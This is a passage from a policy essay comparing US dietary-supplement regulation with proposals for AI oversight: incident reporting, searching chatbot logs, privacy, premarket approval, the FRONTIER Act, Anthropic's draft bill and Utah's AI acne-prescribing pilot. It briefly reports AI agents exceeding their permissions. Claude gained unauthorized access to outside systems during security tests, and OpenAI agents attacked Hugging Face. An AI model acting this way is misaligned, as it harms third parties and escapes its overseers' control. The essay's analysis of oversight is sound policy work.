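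AI developers would face the same problem. The developer that searched its logs most carefully would probably report the most incidents and look the most dangerous. A regulator could reduce this unfairness by requiring each developer to report how many conversations it searched and how it searched them, along with the number of incidents it found.

Reports of harm are much more informative when they include a denominator, such as miles driven. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis over 56.7 million miles with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the count.

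The system has also caught a company hiding harm. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. It later recalled all 950 of its robotaxis and paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. But there was video of the crash, and a state regulator was also asking questions. A false report about a chatbot would be harder to expose if the developer had the only copy of the conversation.

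Late reports are a problem even when the data arrives automatically. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for submitting many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### What device reports miss

The FDA's system for medical devices is closer to what a chatbot regulator would need, because many AI devices give information that a doctor then acts on. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses.

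*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described harm, 66% described a hazard that could have led to harm, and 4% described near misses in which somebody intervened in time. Most reports (82%) involved problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. A chatbot developer that reported only technical faults might therefore leave out some of the most harmful cases, in which the software worked as designed but the user misunderstood it or trusted it too much.

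Many device reports contain too little detail to be useful. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%) and could not tell whether it had in another 148 (34%).

*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found fewer than 1,000 reports from 2010 through 2023 about more than 800 AI devices, with a handful of products accounting for nearly all of them. This doesn't show that the other devices were safe. If a program misses a tumor on a scan, nothing appears to be broken, and the patient may not learn of the cancer for years. The FDA's reporting form is also better suited to a cracked part than to a model that has become less accurate because a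 hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice can also go unnoticed, since the person who follows it may never connect it with a later illness.

### Finding harm without waiting for complaints

A supplement maker knows how many bottles it shipped, but it usually learns of an illness only if someone contacts the company. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can store every conversation with its date and the model version. It can search those conversations for harm that nobody has complained about, and it knows how many people used the product.

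A company that searches its own records can find harmful incidents, but it can also easily miss some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests with internet access. The company noticed those transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth case in them, from January. It might have taken longer to find that case if no outsider had been due to look at its records.

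Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious. The company discovered the Philadelphia tip almost three weeks after publishing this result. It considers the tip much less severe than the break-ins, so the discovery doesn't contradict the result. But a search for break-ins gives little information about how many false statements a model has submitted to strangers.

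Companies that look for incidents may find more than a regulator can read. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A regulator that received a separate report on each one could, like the FDA, have many reports but too few details to act on. It should instead ask for full accounts of the serious cases and monthly totals for the rest.

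Logs also end when the user closes the app, so they don't show whether the user followed the advice. A developer that releases a model for download has no logs of what people do with it, so it knows about as little about its users as a supplement maker does.

### What 1.2 million users a week means

Only a company with logs could have made OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives

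800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The estimate depends on how well OpenAI recognizes such conversations. If its method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of the total. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

The company also reported that its newest model had responded as intended in 91% of a set of test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 9%. Applying 9% to the 1.2 million people would therefore probably overestimate how many get a bad response each week, at 108,000. To measure the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI would have to grade a random sample of real conversations.

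Neither figure shows that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In a US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. If each of them showed signs of it in five or six weeks of that year, about 0.15% of adults would show signs in an average week without any influence from a chatbot. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's users include teenagers and people outside the US, but OpenAI's figure is about what one might expect if ChatGPT had no effect. It would also fit with ChatGPT helping many of these people and harming some.

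A developer can learn more about cause by running a randomized comparison of versions of its model, which the FDA could never have done for ephedra. Suppose it randomly gives 10 million users a new version while another 10 million keep the old one. In the first week, 15,000 users of the old version and 17,000 users of the new one show signs of suicidal planning. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 350, so the new version almost certainly changed what users said.

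But the developer still wouldn't know whether the new version was worse. It might be encouraging suicidal thoughts, or it might be making people more willing to admit to thoughts they already had, which could help them. To find out, reviewers would have to read a sample of the conversations, and researchers would have to follow up with users who agreed to take part.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have not told their families or doctors. If they know the company is searching their conversations for signs of suicide risk, some may stop talking about suicide and lose a source of help. Stored conversations can also end up with people who don't work on safety. In November 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs in a copyright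 case.

OpenAI already scans for these conversations, so reporting totals to a regulator would expose little more about any user. The regulator would need the number of users, the number flagged, the model version and the detector's error rate, but no names or messages. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for a similar purpose. Claude summarizes conversations without private details and groups the summaries, and staff see only groups above a minimum size.

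That protection can hide a rare and deadly failure, which may involve too few people to form a group. There also needs to be a separate way to report individual cases. A user, a relative or a doctor could report an injury to the regulator and consent to the release of the relevant conversation. In the bromide case, the doctors could then have found out what ChatGPT had told their patient.

The objection is stronger against keeping conversations longer than a company otherwise would. OpenAI generally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. If a company took 72 days to find a dangerous answer, as Anthropic did with the Philadelphia tip, a conversation deleted on the first day would have been erased weeks earlier. Lawmakers could require companies to keep deleted chats for months, or they could keep the 30-day limit and require companies to search sooner.

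## Approval before sale, for supplements and for AI

Incident reports, lawsuits and most audits concern products that people are already using. Premarket review requires the seller to satisfy a public authority before the product goes on sale. Drug makers must go through it, supplement makers face only a partial version, and no federal law requires it of chatbot developers. In 2026 a large doctors' group asked Congress to require approval for supplements. Members of Congress also worked on bills to oversee the most capable AI models, though the leading House bill would not require approval.

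### The notice for new ingredients

For new ingredients, DSHEA requires a partial version of approval before sale, a 75-day notice to FDA. FDA's *New Dietary Ingredients in Dietary Supplements* explains that the seller may rely on any kind of safety evidence, although the agency recommends at least a thorough search of the scientific literature. Selling a product without a required notice is illegal even if the product is harmless.

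Older ingredients are exempt, but no authoritative list of them exists, so each company decides whether its ingredient qualifies and keeps the proof.

Sellers also don't have to file a notice if the ingredient is already in the food supply in the same chemical form. Under the "generally recognized as safe" exemption for food, a company can decide for itself that an extract is safe in food, put it in a snack bar without telling the FDA, and then sell the same extract in capsules without filing a notice.

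In August 2026 the FDA proposed making companies report such decisions, according to Nutritional Outlook's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification, First Federal Definition of Ultra-Processed Foods* (2026). The agency would then at least know about the snack bar. But the law firm Haynes Boone notes that a company could keep selling while the FDA considered its report, and that companies can't use these reports for supplement ingredients. Industry lawyers also doubt that the FDA has the legal authority to require them.

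### How often companies file

Steven Tave, who then ran the FDA's supplement office, gave the agency's best-known estimate of missing notices at a 2019 public meeting (Long, 2024, *Number of unfiled NDIs is hard to pin down in supplement sector*). He estimated that at least 46,000 products had entered the market since 1994 and supposed that 10% of them needed a notice, which gives 4,600. The FDA had received about 1,100, so more than three-quarters were missing.

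FDA later misstated its own figure. Its draft guidance *Policy Regarding Certain New Dietary Ingredients and Dietary Supplements* (2022) gives 4,600 as the number of notices that companies failed to submit, but Tave had calculated that companies owed 4,600 notices and that about 3,500 of them were missing.

The 10% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If 5% of the products needed a notice, companies filed almost half of the required notices, and if only 2.4% did, they filed all of them. The trade group CRN asked the FDA to withdraw the estimate, pointing out that many products contain only older ingredients, but CRN declined to offer its own number. Robert Durkin, a former deputy director of the supplement office, thought the number of required notices was probably above 4,600.

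There is better evidence that at least some companies skip the notice. Several told the FDA informally that they should have filed and that their paperwork was ready, but that they feared a late submission would draw attention to them. In 2022 the agency proposed a 180-day window in which companies could file late without being punished. Two years later the plan was still a draft, and SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA 'enforcement discretion' on NDIs takes back seat* reported that finishing it was a low priority.

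A company that files a notice gives the FDA a reason to look at its product, and after 90 days the agency publishes the notice, apart from trade secrets. The FDA's response can also discourage filing. *The New Dietary Ingredient Safety Provision of DSHEA* (2005), a law article critical of the FDA, describes how the agency declined to review a company's safety evidence for CLA, a fatty acid, because it had concluded that the product could not be sold as a supplement. A company that doesn't file avoids these risks, and the FDA may never notice.

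### Approval or a list

In *ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health*, the American College of Physicians (2026) called on Congress to require registration, an evidence-based review and FDA approval before a supplement goes on sale. It also wants supplements to meet the United States Pharmacopeia's quality standards, and wants the FDA to be able to order a recall without first asking for a voluntary one. In *The American College of Physicians Proposes Modernizing DSHEA Framework*, McEvoy (2026) notes that the approval requirement would cover products already on the market.

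Two trade associations rejected the plan. The Natural Products Association (2026) said the plan would regulate supplements as pharmaceuticals, raise prices and keep people from safe products. Its president, Daniel Fabricant, argued that the FDA can already inspect factories, assess new ingredients and order recalls. The FDA does have these legal powers, but it can't assess an ingredient it doesn't know about.

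CRN's reply was more conciliatory. According to Nutrition Insight's *NPA and CRN reject ACP call for US supplement regulatory overhaul*, CRN said that most of the problems the doctors describe, such as hidden drugs and claims to treat disease, are already illegal. It wants more money for enforcement and worries that reviewing every vitamin would take FDA staff away from the worst offenders. CRN is right that someone who secretly adds sildenafil to a pill won't be honest in an application. But its argument doesn't cover legal ingredients that turn out to be dangerous.

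CRN supports a more modest reform, the *Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026*, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in January. Companies would send the FDA their contact details and each product's label, ingredients, directions, warnings and health claims. The FDA would put most of this in a public database but keep the exact amounts in proprietary blends confidential. Companies would have 18 months to list existing products and would list new ones when sales begin. A listing would be complete once the company had filled in every field, and the bill explicitly gives the FDA no power to require approval.

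The Natural Products Association opposes even this, calling the list a potential "litigation trap". The bill is Durbin's third attempt, and he retires in January 2027. Sherman reported in July that it was still in committee.

### What each rule would have meant for ephedra

Companies were selling ephedra before DSHEA passed, so it counted as an old ingredient and they did not have to notify the FDA. The table compares that situation with the two proposals.

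| Rule | Covers ephedra? | What the seller must give the FDA | If safety evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-day notice | no | nothing | sales continue |
| Listing Act | yes | label, ingredients, amounts and contact details | sales continue |
| ACP's plan | yes | evidence for a review | no approval |

A list would have helped the FDA investigate the reports of harm it received, because staff could have looked up how much ephedra and caffeine each product was supposed to contain. But they still wouldn't have known how many people took each product, and Metabolife could still have kept its customers' complaints to itself. The government would also still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

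Approval before sale would have required Nutraceutical Corporation to produce evidence that its low doses were safe, instead of leaving the FDA to show that they were dangerous. The sellers would have lost sales during the seven years between the FDA's first proposal and its ban, unless Congress had let existing products stay on the market during the review.

That exception would probably be necessary, because the ACP puts the number of supplements on sale at up to 100,000. To review them all in ten years, the FDA would have to review 10,000 a year, more than 200 times the average number of new-ingredient notices it has received. It could save a lot of work by reviewing ingredients instead of products and starting with stimulants and weight-loss pills. Some harmless herbs would still be withdrawn from sale because nobody would pay for the trials.

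### The argument for licensing AI

Proposals to regulate AI like drugs are older than ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal law would be poorly suited to complex algorithms because their workings are hard to explain and their harms are hard to trace. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and danger. It could impose disclosure rules and limits on use, and keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

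The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, applied the idea of approval before sale to general-purpose AI models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended several "approval gates" during a model's development and release. At each gate, the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough to continue, and regulators would have broad access to the developer's information.

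The AI Now Institute, an American research group, studied the FDA's history in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and concluded that the agency has the most leverage before a product reaches the market. By requiring trials, the FDA also made companies produce a large body of drug knowledge that they might otherwise never have paid for.

An approval system for AI would make a developer produce its evidence before it advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers, so regulators wouldn't have to subpoena that evidence three years later. The supplement cases support such a requirement. Metabolife had thousands of complaints but no duty to analyze them, and Quincy never ran a second trial to check its subgroup results.

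### When approval works

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation as a system in which the government gives permission only after the seller runs a minimum set of experiments. They find four ways the most capable AI models fit such a system poorly.

The first difficulty is that an AI product is hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but a regulator could license an AI model, each update to it, or each app that uses it. One company may also train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to schools, and it isn't obvious which should run the experiments.

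Another difficulty is that nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe that no AI model has yet caused. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers can count heart attacks in the treated and placebo groups.

A drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, but an AI agent can attack a company that never bought it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the models were still experimental, so a check required only before sale would have come too late.

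Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They think regulators could learn from lighter rules and better tests, which may reduce some of the difficulties. Their objections are also much weaker for narrow products. An app that treats depression has a defined use, and researchers can compare its users with a control group, so the FDA can already review such apps as medical devices.

### A House bill that licenses auditors

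Federal officials currently get early access to some models, but only if developers agree. *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reports that a 2026 executive order asks companies to submit advanced models 30 days before release. Unlike the supplement notice, submission gives the government the product itself.

The leading House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license auditors instead of models. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and LegiScan lists it as pending in committee. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a reason for relying on private auditors instead of a government laboratory: "the tests don't exist yet".

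The bill's duties depend on a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a risk report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. The bill counts any loss of control as such an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Larger developers would also need a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and an annual audit of whether they follow it.

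The strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The auditor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test much like the one the FDA used for ephedra.

With AI, that test could permit very large risks. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to its users and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion, which is less than the benefit. If the auditor compared only those two figures, the model would pass, even though most of the people who might suffer the damage would have had no say in the decision.

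Auditors would also have a reason to be strict. They could lose their licenses if a model they had verified turned out to fall short, unless they had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

Developers wouldn't need permission to release a model. But if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to suspend it, including for internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

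These emergency powers would not cover a chatbot that harmed users one at a time, because the bill defines catastrophe in nearly the same way as California's SB 53. The bill would block state rules on frontier audits and incident reports, but it would preserve general consumer protection laws like those used in the suits against OpenAI.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government authority to block or delay dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026). In October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill as a much weaker version of those ideas.

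| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers | auditors with a federal license | evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | the Secretary of Commerce | a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When the government must prove its case | at a hearing, if the developer asks for one | in court, to get an order |
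| Can an agency set standards for evaluators? | yes | no |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

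The draft resembles DSHEA in both its burden of proof and its lack of deference. But a dangerous AI model could cause harm much faster than ephedra did, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that under self-certification, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but a developer could still switch to a more lenient evaluator the following year.

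A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an official who can shut down a model by order could use that power to punish a company. Some Democratic lawmakers had called the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic erratic. The FRONTIER Act's short time limits and hearings reduce this danger but don't remove it. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

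*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law.

Semafor reported in September that a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not yet public.

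### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying approval in stages. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision after the system makes it. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

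The pilot suits this approach because the task is narrow, most mistakes should be minor, and a doctor can judge each decision. The early stages also produce evidence from real patients while a doctor can still step in.

But 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare problems. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit is 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases.

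The weekly sample therefore matters, especially if the system changes. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 2% and physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. The chance that they see no errors would be 67% after one week, but only 20% after four. For the stages to work as a test, the state would need to decide in advance how many errors would stop the pilot or send it back to an earlier stage.

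General-purpose chatbots would be harder to approve this way. A doctor can review an acne prescription in a few minutes, but nobody can review every conversation with the first 100,000 users, and a long conversation may go wrong only after weeks.

### What approval would cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If a regulator had taken ten months to review it, which is the FDA's usual target for an ordinary new drug, approval would have come in June 2026, when the company was already selling GPT-5.5. People would have gone ten months without whatever benefits the model offered, and safety improvements in the newer model would also have been delayed. A wait like that can put a small company out of business, as may have happened to Woebot.

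Delay also has benefits, but they are harder to see because nobody knows which harms it prevented. Reviewers have a reason to be too slow, because the public will blame them for approving a product that kills someone but will rarely notice a useful product they delayed.

Approval also favors large companies. If a review cost $20 million, a developer with $50 million in revenue would spend 40% of that revenue on it, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.4%. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers are meant to avoid this, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the bill as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But the tiers are based on the assumption that dangerous models are expensive. As training gets cheaper, a small developer might build a dangerous model. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

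Regulators may also become too close to the companies they oversee, a problem economists call capture. Fees from drug makers pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and people move between the agency and the industry. The pressure on AI auditors could be stronger. Only a handful of companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so an auditor that offended one client could lose a large share of its income. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to show that they are independent of the industry, and congressional auditors would report on the problem every year.

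Approval could even produce new misleading safety claims. If a company advertised that a licensed auditor had verified its model, parents might conclude the chatbot was safe for their children, even though the auditor had assessed only catastrophic risk.

Products that change after approval cause trouble in both industries. In March 2026 the FDA held a meeting on questions such as when a new manufacturing method turns an old supplement ingredient into a new one, according to Alston & Bird's *Out with the Old?* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the agency's partial solution for AI medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, those changes don't each need a new application.

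This suits the devices the FDA has authorized so far, about three-quarters of which are for radiology. The maker of a tumor-detection program can promise that no update will make the program miss more tumors. But a chatbot developer would have to set limits for thousands of uses, including some it would discover only after training the new model.
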